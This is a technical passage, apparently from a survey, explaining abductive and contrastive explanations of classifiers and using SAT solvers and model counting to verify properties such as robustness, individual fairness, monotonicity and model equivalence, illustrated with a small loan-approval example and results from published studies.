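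With a fixed list of features, every prediction has at least one AXp, because fixing all the features leaves only the original input. *On the Limits of Sufficient Explanations* (2026) shows that a prediction may have none when the inputs are graphs or strings and an explanation is a part of the input. For example, the review "good" is part of the review "not good". If the classifier labels the two differently, even the whole review "good" is not a sufficient explanation of its own label, because "not good" also contains it.

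### The deletion algorithm

Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva compute an AXp by starting with all the features and trying to drop each one in turn. Each time, an entailment check tests whether the values of the other remaining features still guarantee the class. The algorithm drops the feature if they do and keeps it if the solver finds a counterexample.

For (1,0,0), the negated prediction is y = 1, and the algorithm needs three calls:

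| Feature to drop | Values still fixed | Solver's result | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (job) | x2 = 0, x3 = 0 | no solution | drop |
| 2 (little debt) | x3 = 0 | (1,1,0), approved | keep |
| 3 (guarantor) | x2 = 0 | (1,0,1), approved | keep |

The result is {2,3}. One pass is enough because removing features from an insufficient set never makes it sufficient, since the guarantee then has to cover more inputs. If the algorithm cannot drop a feature now, it cannot drop it later, when fewer values are fixed.

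The order in which the algorithm tries to drop features can affect which AXp it returns. The applicant (1,1,1) has a job, little debt and a guarantor, and gets the loan. In the order 1, 2, 3, the algorithm drops the job and the debt and returns {3}. If it tries the guarantor first, it drops that feature and returns {1,2}. Both sets are AXps, but {3} is smaller. An AXp is minimal in the sense that it has no superfluous feature, but another AXp may have fewer features.

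A similar algorithm finds a CXp. It starts with all features free to change, then fixes each one at its original value if the class can still change. For (1,0,0), it can fix x1 and x2, because changing x3 alone gives (1,0,1), which has a different class. It cannot also fix x3, so it returns {3} with (1,0,1) as the witness.

The deletion algorithm makes one solver call per feature, and each call may take a long time. *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification* (Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues) describes a variant that uses binary search to test features in blocks. It needs on the order of k log m calls, where m is the number of features and k is the size of the largest AXp. For an image of 784 pixels with AXps of at most 20 pixels, this is roughly 200 calls. Binary search doesn't reduce the number of calls if the AXps contain most of the features.

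### Conflicts and corrections

SAT researchers had already studied both kinds of explanation under other names. For the input (1,0,0), we can treat the six clauses of the encoding and y = 1 as hard constraints, and x1 = 1, x2 = 0 and x3 = 0 as soft ones. The constraints contradict each other because the model assigns this input to class 0.

A minimal unsatisfiable subset is a set of soft constraints that contradicts the hard ones and has no proper subset that does. The only one in this example is {x2 = 0, x3 = 0}, which corresponds to the AXp. A minimal correction subset is a set of soft constraints whose removal resolves the contradiction, and no proper subset of it is enough. The two in this example, {x2 = 0} and {x3 = 0}, correspond to the CXps.

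Marques-Silva stresses that programs that explain classifiers can reuse existing algorithms for finding and listing such subsets. The MaxSAT query for the smallest change that would get this applicant's loan approved was a search for a smallest correction subset, and so for a smallest CXp.

### How AXps and CXps determine each other

A set of features hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one feature with each of them. The AXps are exactly the minimal sets that hit every CXp, and vice versa. This duality builds on Reiter's theory of diagnosis.

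A set S of features is sufficient exactly when it contains at least one feature from every CXp, so the AXps are the minimal sets that do this. To prove this, first suppose that S contains no feature from some CXp. We can then change the class by changing only the features in that CXp, so S is not sufficient. Conversely, suppose that S is not sufficient. Some input then agrees with the original on S but has a different class. The features on which the two inputs differ must contain a CXp, and none of them are in S.

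For the other half, changing only the features in Y can change the class exactly when the features outside Y don't guarantee the class. This means that the features outside Y don't contain an AXp, so every AXp includes at least one feature in Y.

| Input | AXps | CXps |
|---|---|---|
| (1,0,0), rejected | {2,3} | {2}, {3} |
| (1,1,1), approved | {3}, {1,2} | {1,3}, {2,3} |

In the first row, a set that hits both {2} and {3} must contain features 2 and 3. In the second row, feature 3 alone hits both CXps, and the only other minimal hitting set takes feature 1 from one CXp and feature 2 from the other.

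### Listing explanations and finding the smallest

MARCO, an algorithm for listing minimal unsatisfiable and correction subsets, uses this duality to list AXps and CXps together. It keeps a second, small formula with one variable per feature, whose solutions are the feature sets not yet ruled out. It repeatedly picks one of these sets and checks whether the set is sufficient.

If so, the algorithm shrinks the set to an AXp and rules out all sets that contain this AXp. If not, it adds features for as long as the set remains insufficient. The features left outside form a CXp, and the algorithm rules out every set that misses it. For (1,1,1), a run might look like this:

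| Set | Sufficient? | Explanation found | Sets ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2,3} | yes | AXp {3} | those with feature 3 |
| {1,2} | yes | AXp {1,2} | those with features 1 and 2 |
| {1} | no | CXp {2,3} | those with neither 2 nor 3 |
| {2} | no | CXp {1,3} | those with neither 1 nor 3 |

These four steps rule out all eight subsets of the features, so the list is complete.

Duality also helps to find an AXp with the fewest features. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva keep a collection of feature sets that every AXp must hit, and repeatedly test a smallest set that hits them all. For each counterexample, they add the set of features on which it differs from the original input.

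For (1,1,1), the collection starts empty, so the first candidate is the empty set. The solver returns the counterexample (0,0,0), which adds {1,2,3}. The next candidate could be {1}, with counterexample (1,0,0), which adds {2,3}. The candidate {2} then fails because of the counterexample (0,1,0), which adds {1,3}. Feature 3 is the only single feature that hits all three sets, and it is sufficient, so {3} is a smallest AXp.

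The search returns a smallest AXp, because every AXp must contain at least one feature from each set in the collection, and the candidate is always a smallest set that does. However, the search may need exponentially many solver calls, while deletion needs one per feature.

### Relevant and necessary features

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one AXp, which by duality means it also belongs to at least one CXp. It is AXp-necessary if it belongs to every AXp, and CXp-necessary if it belongs to every CXp.

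For the rejected applicant (1,0,0), debt and guarantor are AXp-necessary, and job is irrelevant. For the approved applicant (1,1,1), all three features are relevant but none is AXp-necessary. The guarantor is CXp-necessary because the applicant stays approved as long as the guarantor remains.

A feature is AXp-necessary exactly when changing that feature alone can change the class, and one solver call can test this. Kolárik and colleagues describe explainers that look for such features first and keep them without testing them again during deletion. The explainers also use CXps with two features. Once the algorithm drops one of the pair, it must keep the other.

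Relevance is harder to test, because a feature missing from one AXp may appear in another. For random forests, Marques-Silva reports that using SAT calls to refine an approximation step by step is orders of magnitude faster than solving the question as a single formula with "for all" and "there exists".

### From a possible change to a guaranteed one

A feature can be irrelevant to a prediction and still affect the result once other features change. The job is irrelevant to the rejection of (1,0,0), and {2} is a CXp because clearing the debt leads to approval if nothing else changes. But if the applicant clears the debt and loses the job, the input becomes (0,1,0), which the model also rejects.

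A CXp only permits a change of class. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva therefore define conjunctive counterfactual explanations, which guarantee the new class. Such an explanation consists of the features to change, a witness that supplies their new values, and a support, meaning the features that must keep their old values. All other features can take any value. The example has two:

| Change | Witness | Support | Guarantee |
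|---|---|---|---|
| x2 to 1 | (1,1,0) | x1 = 1 | approval, with or without a guarantor |
| x3 to 1 | (1,0,1) | none | approval, whatever the job and the debt |

To compute an explanation, the algorithm finds a contrastive explanation (CXp) with a witness, then computes an abductive explanation (AXp) for that witness. If the witness is (1,1,0), the algorithm cannot drop feature 1, because (0,1,0) is rejected, but it can drop feature 3, so the AXp is {1,2}. Feature 2 is the change, so feature 1 is the support.

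The second step doesn't need to test the changed features, because every AXp of the witness contains them. Suppose an AXp left one out. We could then restore that feature's old value and still get the new class, so a smaller change would have been enough, which contradicts the minimality of the CXp.

An alternative definition follows the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, who treat "if A were true, B would be true" as correct when B holds in all the closest situations where A holds. If distance is the number of changed features, the closest approved inputs to (1,0,0) are (1,1,0) and (1,0,1), so the explanation is "little debt or a guarantor". Computing it requires finding all the closest inputs that have a different class.

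Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva tested their method on 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 7 to 60 features. For each dataset they trained a boosted tree ensemble and a ReLU network with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons. The method finished on every prediction, usually within seconds. The table gives averages:

| | Boosted trees | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|
| Features in an ordinary AXp | 9.0 | 19.7 |
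| Features to change | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Features in the support | 8.2 | 20.6 |
| Share of features that can take any value | 58.3% | 17.4% |
| Explanations that cover only the witness | 0.2% | 21.8% |

The changes are short for both types of model, but the guarantees are much narrower for networks. In more than a fifth of the network cases, every unchanged feature had to keep its exact value. The solver often returned a witness close to the boundary between classes, where small changes can reverse the result. Choosing a witness with a larger lead for the new class raised the share of free features to 22.2% and lowered the share of explanations that cover only the witness to 11.8%.

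The 58.3% figure for boosted trees partly reflects features the models never use. For instance, the ensemble for the promoters dataset uses only one of 58 features, so the other 57 are free in every explanation. Among the features the ensembles use, an average of 48.9% are free.

Listing all the closest inputs was much harder and exceeded the five-minute limit per case in 428 of the boosted-tree cases. The completed cases had 118 closest inputs on average and at most 17,697.

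Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva also compared their explanations with those of three popular tools that each return a single input with a different class. Their method changed no more features than DiCE in 87% of the tree cases and 80% of the network cases. The same was true against Growing Spheres and a method by Wachter and colleagues in at least 95% of cases for both types of model. The comparison with Wachter's method is somewhat unfair, because that method minimizes the total size of the changes rather than the number of features changed.

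Users could also add a guarantee to another tool's result by computing an AXp for the input it returns. But the AXp may leave out some of the recommended changes, because the tool may have changed more than necessary. This happened for 22.6% of the inputs that DiCE returned for boosted trees.

### Explanations with sets of values

An AXp fixes each of its features at one exact value. For features with more than two values, this can be needlessly narrow. Ji and Darwiche (2023), in *A New Class of Explanations for Classifiers with Non-Binary Features*, use the example of Susan, a patient who is at least 55, has blood type A and is overweight. A classifier judges Susan susceptible to a disease. Their description implies these answers for patients of at least 55:

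| Blood type | Underweight | Normal weight | Overweight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | yes | yes |
| AB | yes | no | yes |
| O | no | no | yes |

One AXp is "at least 55 and blood type A", but blood type B with the same age condition would also guarantee the answer. Ji and Darwiche's general sufficient reason is therefore "at least 55 and blood type A or B". They also describe a second classifier that has the same ordinary AXps and CXps for Susan, but its general reason includes blood types A and O instead. The two classifiers can therefore be distinguished by their general reasons but not by their ordinary explanations.

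The CXps improve in a similar way. One of Susan's CXps consists of weight and blood type. Changing both allows six combinations, of which only three give a "no". Ji and Darwiche replace this CXp with two general necessary reasons, each of which describes changes that always reverse the answer:

- change the blood type to O and the weight to normal or underweight;
- change the weight to normal and the blood type to AB or O.

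Together, these cover the three combinations that work. The guarantee depends on Susan's age group staying the same, whereas a conjunctive counterfactual lets every feature vary except those in the change and the support.

### Explanations with ranges

For numeric features, a range is usually more informative than a single number. In *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023) start from an AXp and enlarge the permitted values of one feature at a time, checking after each step that the prediction still follows.

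In one example, a model computes a student's final score as the larger of the mark for an optional project and the weighted sum 0.3 · quiz + 0.6 · exam + 0.1 · homework. All marks run from 0 to 10, and a score of at least 7 but under 9 gives a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 for the project gets a final score of 8.

One AXp contains the quiz and the project. With a quiz mark of 5, the weighted sum is at most 1.5 + 6 + 1 = 8.5, and the project mark keeps the score at 8 or above. The inflated explanation allows quiz marks from 0 to 6.6 and project marks from 7 to 8.8. The exact upper limits are just under 6.67 and 9, so expanding the ranges in steps of 0.2 misses the top of each.

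Small steps require many solver calls, but with large steps the search can stop well before the limit. Rocha Filho and colleagues avoid this trade-off by solving one optimization problem per limit. For the upper limit of the quiz mark, their Onestep method finds the lowest mark above 5 at which the grade can change, then sets the limit slightly below it.

Onestep can still use up all the available room on the first feature. Suppose a class holds whenever u + v ≤ 10, both features run from 0 to 10, and the input is u = v = 3. Extending u fully gives it a range of 0 to 7, so v cannot go above 3. A second method, Twostep, first extends each range part of the way, then extends each as far as possible. If the first step extends each range by half the available room, Twostep gives u a range of 0 to 6 and v a range of 0 to 4.

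Rocha Filho and colleagues measured how many instances an average explanation covers in each of 12 datasets. For neural networks, Twostep's largest relative gain over Onestep was 72.6%, on a dataset about types of glass, but coverage there rose only from 1.46 instances to 2.52. On a blood-donation dataset with four features and 748 instances, it rose from about 150 to 162. On the five datasets with the most features, from 13 to 34, the network explanations covered between 1.00 and 1.07 instances with either method, so almost all of them applied only to the instance they explained.

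### Explanations with relations between features

Ranges for separate features cannot express a condition on their sum. Kolárik and colleagues illustrate this with a small network whose three inputs lie between 0 and 4. It predicts class 1 when

ReLU(2x1 + x3) ≥ 4 · ReLU(x2 − x1 − x3).

For the input (1,1,3), they compare three explanations of class 1:

| Type | Explanation | Share of all inputs covered |
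|---|---|---|
| AXp | x1 = 1 and x3 = 3 | 0% (a line) |
| Ranges | x1 from 1 to 4 and x3 from 3 to 4 | 19% |
| Relation | x1 + x3 ≥ 4 | 50% |

The relation is sufficient because x2 is at most 4. If x1 + x3 is at least 4, the right-hand side of the network's condition is 0, so the network predicts class 1.

*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) finds such relations by Craig interpolation. Let A be the statement that the features have the given values, and let B combine the network's formula with the negated prediction. A and B contradict each other, and an algorithm can derive an interpolant from the solver's proof of this contradiction. An interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only the variables that A and B share, which here are the features. The original input satisfies the interpolant because the interpolant follows from A, and any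 input that satisfies it gets the same class because it contradicts B.

The method can also start from an existing AXp or set of ranges and generalize it, or leave selected features unchanged. But the user has limited control over the form of the result, which may combine many inequalities. Kolárik and colleagues say that generality and readability often conflict. One remedy is to plot two features at a time, such as age and cholesterol in a model of heart-attack risk. A plot that fixes the other features is precise but shows only one slice of the explanation. A projection shows every pair of values that occurs in the explanation for some setting of the other features, so it can make the explanation look more general than it is.

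### One prediction can have very many AXps

Consider again the function that is 1 when both features are 1 in at least one of 20 separate pairs. If all 40 features are 0, the class is 0. To guarantee class 0, we must fix one feature in each pair at 0. There are 2²⁰ ways to choose these features, so this prediction has over a million AXps.

A single AXp is harder to interpret when the same decision has many. The order in which features are deleted determines which AXp the applicant receives, so a lender could choose an order that produces an inoffensive explanation. Even if that AXp omits gender, another AXp for the same decision might include it. Testing whether gender is relevant shows whether any AXp contains it, without listing them all.

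Supporters of formal explanations also reply that a single formula can summarize all of a prediction's explanations, and that some compiled circuits yield this formula in linear time. *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022) calls it the complete reason, and its prime implicants are the AXps. In the example, the complete reason is that each pair contains at least one 0, which takes only 20 short clauses to write.

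Listing CXps instead of AXps sometimes helps too. The prediction with a million AXps has only 20 CXps, one for each pair. But if all 40 features are 1, there are 20 AXps and over a million CXps.

### An AXp can contain most of the features

The networks in the counterfactual experiments had AXps with 19.7 features on average, while the datasets averaged 27 features. A list of 20 exact values is hard to use as a reason. Some of this length may come from the algorithm, since deletion does not look for the smallest AXp, and some may come from impossible inputs that the formula fails to exclude. But if even the smallest AXp is long, the length is a property of the model, because no shorter list of exact values guarantees the prediction.

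Weakening the guarantee can make explanations shorter. Distance-restricted AXps only have to hold for inputs within a chosen distance of the original. Marques-Silva sees no observable improvement since 2019 in computing ordinary AXps for neural networks, and describes the restricted version as an alternative line of research. Probabilistic explanations allow a small share of exceptions. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) treats size as crucial to whether an explanation helps and notes that probabilistic explanations can be arbitrarily smaller than the smallest AXp.

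CXps often avoid the problem, since they averaged only about two features for the same networks. They suit an applicant who wants to know what to change, but they do not replace a reason for the decision. Ranges loosen each condition without removing any features, and Rocha Filho and colleagues' coverage results suggest this helps little when there are many features.

It is unclear how much these improvements help people. A literature search found no study that gave users AXps, CXps or their range-based versions and measured whether the users understood or predicted the model better. Researchers instead measure properties such as the number of features in an explanation and the share of inputs it covers. Rocha Filho and colleagues support their preference for short explanations with a 1956 psychology paper, which predates AXps.

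## Which properties of a whole classifier can be verified?

A lender may need to show that its model follows a rule for every applicant, as well as explain individual decisions. The entailment check works for such rules too. The solver searches for an input, or a pair of inputs, that breaks the rule. If it finds that no solution exists, the rule always holds. If it runs out of time, the result is inconclusive.

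### Can a class occur under given conditions?

Reachability is the simplest of these questions. For a condition C and a class c, the claim is

for every input x: if C holds for x, then κ(x) ≠ c.

The solver gets the classifier's formula, the condition and the class c. Suppose the bank in the loan example wants to prove that no applicant who lacks both a steady job and a guarantor is approved. We add x1 = 0, x3 = 0 and y = 1 to the six clauses. The clause (¬a ∨ x1) forces a = 0, which makes (¬y ∨ a ∨ x3) false, so the claim holds. If the condition is x2 = 0 instead, the solver can return (0,0,1), an approved applicant who has debts and a guarantor.

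A solution can also be the desired result. If the bank wants to be sure that debts do not exclude people altogether, the solution (0,0,1) confirms it.

Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, checked properties of models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The data describe 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake by groundwater depth, slope, strength of shaking and distance to the nearest free face, such as a riverbank. One property is that a model should not predict spreading where the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres. A boosted ensemble with 82.5% accuracy violated it, because the solver found a site with groundwater at 5.001 metres where the model gave spreading a probability of 52%.

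The ensemble also predicted spreading for a site more than 2.5 kilometres from a free face under very weak shaking. Only four training sites meet those conditions, and none spread, so a test on held-out data was unlikely to expose the error.

Kumar also examined a violation with SHAP, a popular tool that divides a prediction into contributions from each feature. The site had groundwater at 5.65 metres, and the model gave spreading a probability of 91%. SHAP ranked groundwater last of the four features. An engineer reading that ranking would see strong shaking and a steep slope, and would probably accept the prediction.

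Stepka and colleagues checked similar if-then rules on ten Bayesian networks trained on credit data. They wrote 11 expert rules, each listing conditions under which the model must judge a person creditworthy. The solver proved that the rule held for only 17 of the 110 combinations of network and rule. Five networks satisfied no rules, and the best satisfied seven. Test accuracy did not reflect this difference, since the network that satisfied seven rules scored 72.3% and one that satisfied none scored 72.4%.

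### Robustness around one input

A prediction is robust if small changes to the input leave the class unchanged. If we measure a change by the number of features it affects, the claim for an input v and a limit d is

for every input x: if x differs from v in at most d features, then κ(x) = κ(v).

To express the limit, we give each feature an indicator eᵢ that can be 1 only if xᵢ = vᵢ. With m features, at most d changes means that at least m − d features are equal:

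e1 + e2 + … + em ≥ m − d

For the rejected applicant (1,0,0) and d = 1, the clauses (¬e1 ∨ x1), (¬e2 ∨ ¬x2) and (¬e3 ∨ ¬x3) allow each indicator eᵢ to be 1 only if feature i is unchanged. The clauses (e1 ∨ e2), (e1 ∨ e3) and (e2 ∨ e3) require at least two indicators to be 1. With y = 1 added, the solver can return (1,1,0), so a single flip changes the class. One-way clauses are enough because setting eᵢ to 0 for an unchanged feature only makes the limit harder to meet.

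The applicant (1,1,1) passes the same test. The model approves whenever the guarantor stays, and if the one change removes the guarantor, the job and the low debt both remain, so the model still approves. No other input in the example is robust to every change of a single feature. In general, a prediction is robust to d changes exactly when each of its contrastive explanations (CXps) has more than d features.

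For features with more than two values, the encoding must define what counts as one change. Changing a colour from red to green flips two indicator variables, so counting flipped indicators would count this one change as two. For tree ensembles, Izza and colleagues treat two values of a feature as equal if they lie in the same interval between thresholds. Naik, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles*, compare the threshold variables instead, so their distance is the number of thresholds crossed. In the boosted Iris model, moving petal length from 1.4 to 5 is one change by the first measure and four by the second.

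Counting changed features also ignores the size of each change, so doubling an income counts the same as adding a cent to it. Robustness checks on images usually limit how much each pixel's value can change, as Tjeng and colleagues did.

Izza and colleagues ran robustness checks on random forests for 31 datasets. They report average running times, all under three seconds, but not how many predictions were robust.

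### Two copies of the classifier

A robustness check compares a known input with an unknown one, but many rules concern pairs of unknown inputs. Checking such a rule requires two copies of the classifier's formula. The second copy has the same six clauses over new variables x1′, x2′, x3′, a′ and y′. The twelve clauses have 64 solutions, one for each ordered pair of applicants. Further constraints link the two inputs and require outputs that break the rule.

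| Rule | Link between the inputs | Outputs demanded | Result for the loan classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A steady job never matters | x2 = x2′, x3 = x3′ | y = 0, y′ = 1 | (0,1,0) and (1,1,0) |
| Better values never hurt | x1 ≤ x1′, x2 ≤ x2′, x3 ≤ x3′ | y = 1, y′ = 0 | no solution |
| No single change ever matters | at least two features equal | y = 0, y′ = 1 | (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), among others |
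| The model agrees with "x2 or x3" | all features equal, and the second copy encodes "x2 or x3" | y ≠ y′ | (0,1,0) |

An equality such as x2 = x2′ takes two clauses, (¬x2 ∨ x2′) and (x2 ∨ ¬x2′), while an inequality such as x1 ≤ x1′ takes one, (¬x1 ∨ x1′). We use the indicators from the robustness check to allow a limited number of differences, with eᵢ now meaning xᵢ = xᵢ′.

A classifier is globally robust if changing a single feature never changes the class. With 0/1 features that can take any combination of values, this property fails for every classifier that assigns both classes. We can start from a rejected applicant and change one feature at a time until we reach an approved one, so at least one of these changes must change the class.

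Numeric features cause the same problem. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, note that violations are inevitable once a decision boundary depends on a continuous feature, because two inputs can lie just on either side of the boundary. They therefore use Athavale and colleagues' version of the rule, which covers only inputs that the model classifies with more than a chosen confidence. This works best when confidence falls gradually towards the boundary, but a tree ensemble's score changes in steps, so it can jump from confident approval to confident rejection at a single threshold.

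### Individual fairness

A classifier is individually fair if two people who differ only in protected attributes always get the same class:

for every pair x, x′: if xᵢ = xᵢ′ for every unprotected feature i, then κ(x) = κ(x′).

Let the steady job be the protected attribute. The copies must agree on x2 and x3, and we require y = 0 and y′ = 1. The reverse order needs no separate check, because swapping the two copies gives the same pairs. Since y = 0, both x3 and a are 0, so x3′ = 0 as well. With y′ = 1, a′ must then be 1, which requires x1′ = 1 and x2′ = 1. The copies agree on x2, so x2 = 1, and a = 0 then requires x1 = 0. The only solution is the pair (0,1,0) and (1,1,0), which represents two people with little debt and no guarantor, of whom only the one with a steady job gets the loan.

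With more than two classes, "different outputs" is harder to encode. Izza and colleagues require only that the first copy's winning class does not win in the second, so the solver does not have to find the second copy's winning class.

They applied the check to four majority-vote forests of 100 trees each:

| Dataset | Subject | Protected attributes | Accuracy | Individually fair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
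| Adult | income | race, gender | 78.4% | no |
| COMPAS | reoffending | race, gender | 58.8% | no |
| German Credit | credit risk | age, gender | 70.0% | yes |
| Ricci | public-sector employment | race | 100% | no |

The Ricci forest classifies the data perfectly but still treats some pair of people differently because of race. Izza and colleagues take the German Credit result as evidence that moderate accuracy and fairness can go together. This is weak evidence, because 70% of the people in that dataset are good credit risks, so a model that approved everybody would be right about 70% of the time and pass every fairness check.

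A single pair of inputs is enough to show that a property fails, but those inputs may not resemble any real case. In *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles*, Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) show two meaningless blobs that a digit classifier labels 3 and 8. Their method steers the solver towards common feature values or excludes regions with little data. The resulting pairs are more convincing, but if the solver excludes a region and finds no solution, violating pairs could still exist there. Finding a pair also doesn't show how many inputs are affected, which requires counting.

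A classifier can also pass this fairness check and still produce unequal outcomes across groups. The definition counts a classifier as fair exactly when changing the protected attribute, with all other inputs fixed, never changes the decision. A developer can guarantee that by deleting the attribute before training. Suppose women in some town are less likely than men to have steady jobs, and a loan classifier uses job status but not gender. It passes the check for gender, yet it may reject women more often. The two-copy query cannot detect this because it only compares people with the same job status.

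Some versions of the definition, such as the one used by Zhao and colleagues, also compare people whose unprotected features differ by up to a small tolerance. Without the confidence condition, this can attribute a difference in decisions to a protected feature when an unprotected one caused it. For example, a model might ignore race and approve everyone with an income of at least 300. If incomes may differ by 1, two people of different races with incomes of 299.5 and 300.4 count as a fairness violation.

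Others require a larger difference in the outputs. Varshney and colleagues can require one probability to be well above 50% and the other well below it. Naik and colleagues require a minimum gap between the two scores, so their check can flag two people even if the model would approve both.

Tree ensembles can also be checked without the second copy. *Explainable Global Fairness Verification of Tree-Based Classifiers* (2022) describes a check that divides the input space into boxes with one class each, then looks for two boxes with different classes that overlap in every unprotected feature. In the loan example, "no job, no guarantor" is a rejection box and "job, little debt, no guarantor" is an approval box. They overlap at x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, which gives the same two applicants as before.

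### Monotonicity

According to *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026), regulation in credit scoring and insurance pricing requires that a risk score not fall when a risk factor rises. For a feature i that should only help, the corresponding rule about classes is

for every pair x, x′: if xᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ and all other features are equal, then κ(x) ≤ κ(x′).

The loan classifier is monotone in all three features, and one query can prove this. We require x1 ≤ x1′, x2 ≤ x2′, x3 ≤ x3′, y = 1 and y′ = 0. Since y′ = 0, x3′ must be 0, so x3 = 0. The first applicant can then be approved only if x1 = 1 and x2 = 1. But then x1′ = 1 and x2′ = 1, which forces y′ = 1. This contradicts y′ = 0, so no pair of applicants violates monotonicity.

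So a steady job breaks the fairness rule but not the monotonicity rule. It can change the decision, though only in the applicant's favour.

Kumar required the predicted risk of spreading never to fall as shaking gets stronger. In the unconstrained ensemble, raising peak ground acceleration from 0.42 g to 0.52 g at one site lowered the log-odds of spreading by 0.15. This breaks the rule even if the predicted class stays the same, because the rule applies to the score.

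XGBoost can enforce monotonicity during training, and the two-copy query proved in 480 seconds that the retrained ensemble was monotone. Checking the 100 trees separately took 0.6 seconds in total and also proves it, because a sum of nondecreasing functions is nondecreasing. If a tree fails this check, however, the ensemble may still be monotone, because other trees may compensate.

Accuracy dropped from 82.5% to 69.3%, and the ensemble still broke the rule about deep groundwater. A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of an effect but not its size, so proximity to a free face could still outweigh the groundwater. Kumar checked five models against four rules, and none satisfied all four. The closest satisfied three and had an accuracy of 67.2%.

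Training can also build such properties into neural networks. *SMiLE* (2025) does this for monotonicity, fairness and robustness. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) starts fair training from networks that an existing verifier has proved individually fair on the whole input space.

The three-copy check of Stepka and colleagues accepts an effect in either direction, as long as it never reverses. A credit network in which more assets always made approval less likely would therefore pass. The researchers tested ten credit networks for whether a person's assets have a monotone effect when five other features are fixed at values such as a high net worth and no debt, and three failed.

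Their algorithm, as printed, also does not require the other features, such as age and income, to be equal in the three copies. If the program omits this constraint too, the solver may have found three people who differ in more than their assets. The seven passes would still be valid, because the solver would have searched more cases than necessary without finding a violation, but the three failures would need checking.

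### Equivalence of two models

Two classifiers κ1 and κ2 are equivalent if

for every input x: κ1(x) = κ2(x).

Suppose the bank considers dropping the job question and approving anyone for whom "x2 or x3" holds. Let z be the output of this simpler model. The copies now encode different functions, so the solver must check both y = 1, z = 0 and y = 0, z = 1. In the first case, z = 0 means that x2 = 0 and x3 = 0, but the original model rejects all such applicants, so there is no solution. This check alone proves that the simpler model approves everyone the original approves. In the second case, the solver returns (0,1,0), an applicant with little debt but no job and no guarantor, which is the only input on which the models differ.

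*Free Lunch in the Forest* (2024) uses equivalence checks to shrink boosted ensembles without changing any prediction. A program removes trees and adjusts the weights of the others so that the predictions match on a set of inputs. A solver searches the whole feature space for an input where the smaller ensemble's prediction differs from the original's. If it finds one, the program adds that input to the set and repeats the process. If it finds none, the two ensembles are equivalent.

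Exact equivalence can force the smaller ensemble to reproduce the original's behaviour on inputs that never occur. *PINE* (2026) therefore requires agreement only on inputs that resemble the data, as measured by a statistical model of how pairs of features vary together. The guarantee depends on that measure, and the two ensembles may disagree on an unusual applicant.

### Properties without a formula

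A solver cannot check that a network reports a pedestrian whenever a camera image shows one, because it would need a formula over pixel values that is true for exactly the images with a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and if someone did, it could replace the network.

For images, a solver can check whether a network's answers are consistent across defined changes to a known image. *veriFIRE* (2026) reports such checks for a network that detects wildfires. Of 2,011 monotonicity queries, the solver proved 56% and found counterexamples for the rest. For a rule about blurred images, it proved 548 cases, found 212 counterexamples and ran out of time on 1,251. Each proof covers the specified changes to one image and does not establish that the network is right about whether there is a fire.

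The same limit applies to tables of data. "Approve only applicants who will repay" is not a rule about the features, because two applicants with identical entries may differ in whether they repay. Kumar points out that satisfying the rules for lateral spreading does not make a model correct. A model that gave every site the same low risk would satisfy all four rules but would be wrong about the 42% of sites where the ground did spread.

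## What can be learned by counting the inputs that satisfy a formula?

Model counting computes the number of solutions of a formula, so it can measure how often a rule is violated, while finding a single violation proves only that the rule fails. Adding y = 1 to the six clauses of the loan example leaves five solutions, so the model approves five of the eight possible applicants. The fairness check in the previous section found two applicants who get different decisions because only one has a steady job. Counting shows that having a steady job changes the decision for one of the four combinations of debt and guarantor.

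Baluta, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications*, argue that such numbers are especially useful for neural networks because training is a statistical process and some misclassified inputs are to be expected. The survey *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) notes that a few counterexamples may be acceptable in a neural network but not in a conventional program.

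### Exact and approximate counts

An exact counter searches much like a SAT solver but continues past the first solution. It sets a variable to 0 and then to 1, and adds the counts from the two branches. If the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it counts each group separately and multiplies the results. A d-DNNF circuit already has this structure, so a single pass through it gives the count.

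When exact counting takes too long, an approximate counter such as ApproxMC can estimate the number of solutions. It adds random XOR constraints, each of which requires an odd or an even number of randomly chosen variables to be 1. Each constraint removes about half the solutions. Once few enough remain, the counter lists them. If n solutions remain after m constraints, the estimate is n · 2^m.

If we require exactly one of x1 and x3 to be 1, three of the five approved applicants remain, so the estimate is 3 · 2 = 6. If we instead require exactly one of x1 and x2 to be 1, two remain, so the estimate is 2 · 2 = 4. The counter repeats this with different random constraints and returns the median estimate.

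The user chooses a tolerance ε and an error probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate lies between the true count divided by 1 + ε and the true count multiplied by 1 + ε. A common choice is ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2. If the true count is 900, the estimate then lies between 500 and 1,620 at least 80% of the time.

A simpler method is to run the classifier on random inputs and record how many have the property. This works well for common properties. But if only one input in a billion has the property, a million samples will probably contain none, whereas a counter can still find and count such inputs.

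### One input can have several solutions

A counter counts solutions, which is the same as counting inputs only if each input has exactly one solution. The six clauses of the loan example meet this condition because the input determines both a and y. The shorter encoding from the first section does not meet it, because it has only the clauses (¬a ∨ x1), (¬a ∨ x2) and (¬y ∨ a ∨ x3), which don't always determine a and y. With y = 1 added, it has six solutions for the five approved applicants. The input (1,1,1) appears twice, once with a = 0 and once with a = 1, because the guarantor is enough for approval whichever value a has.

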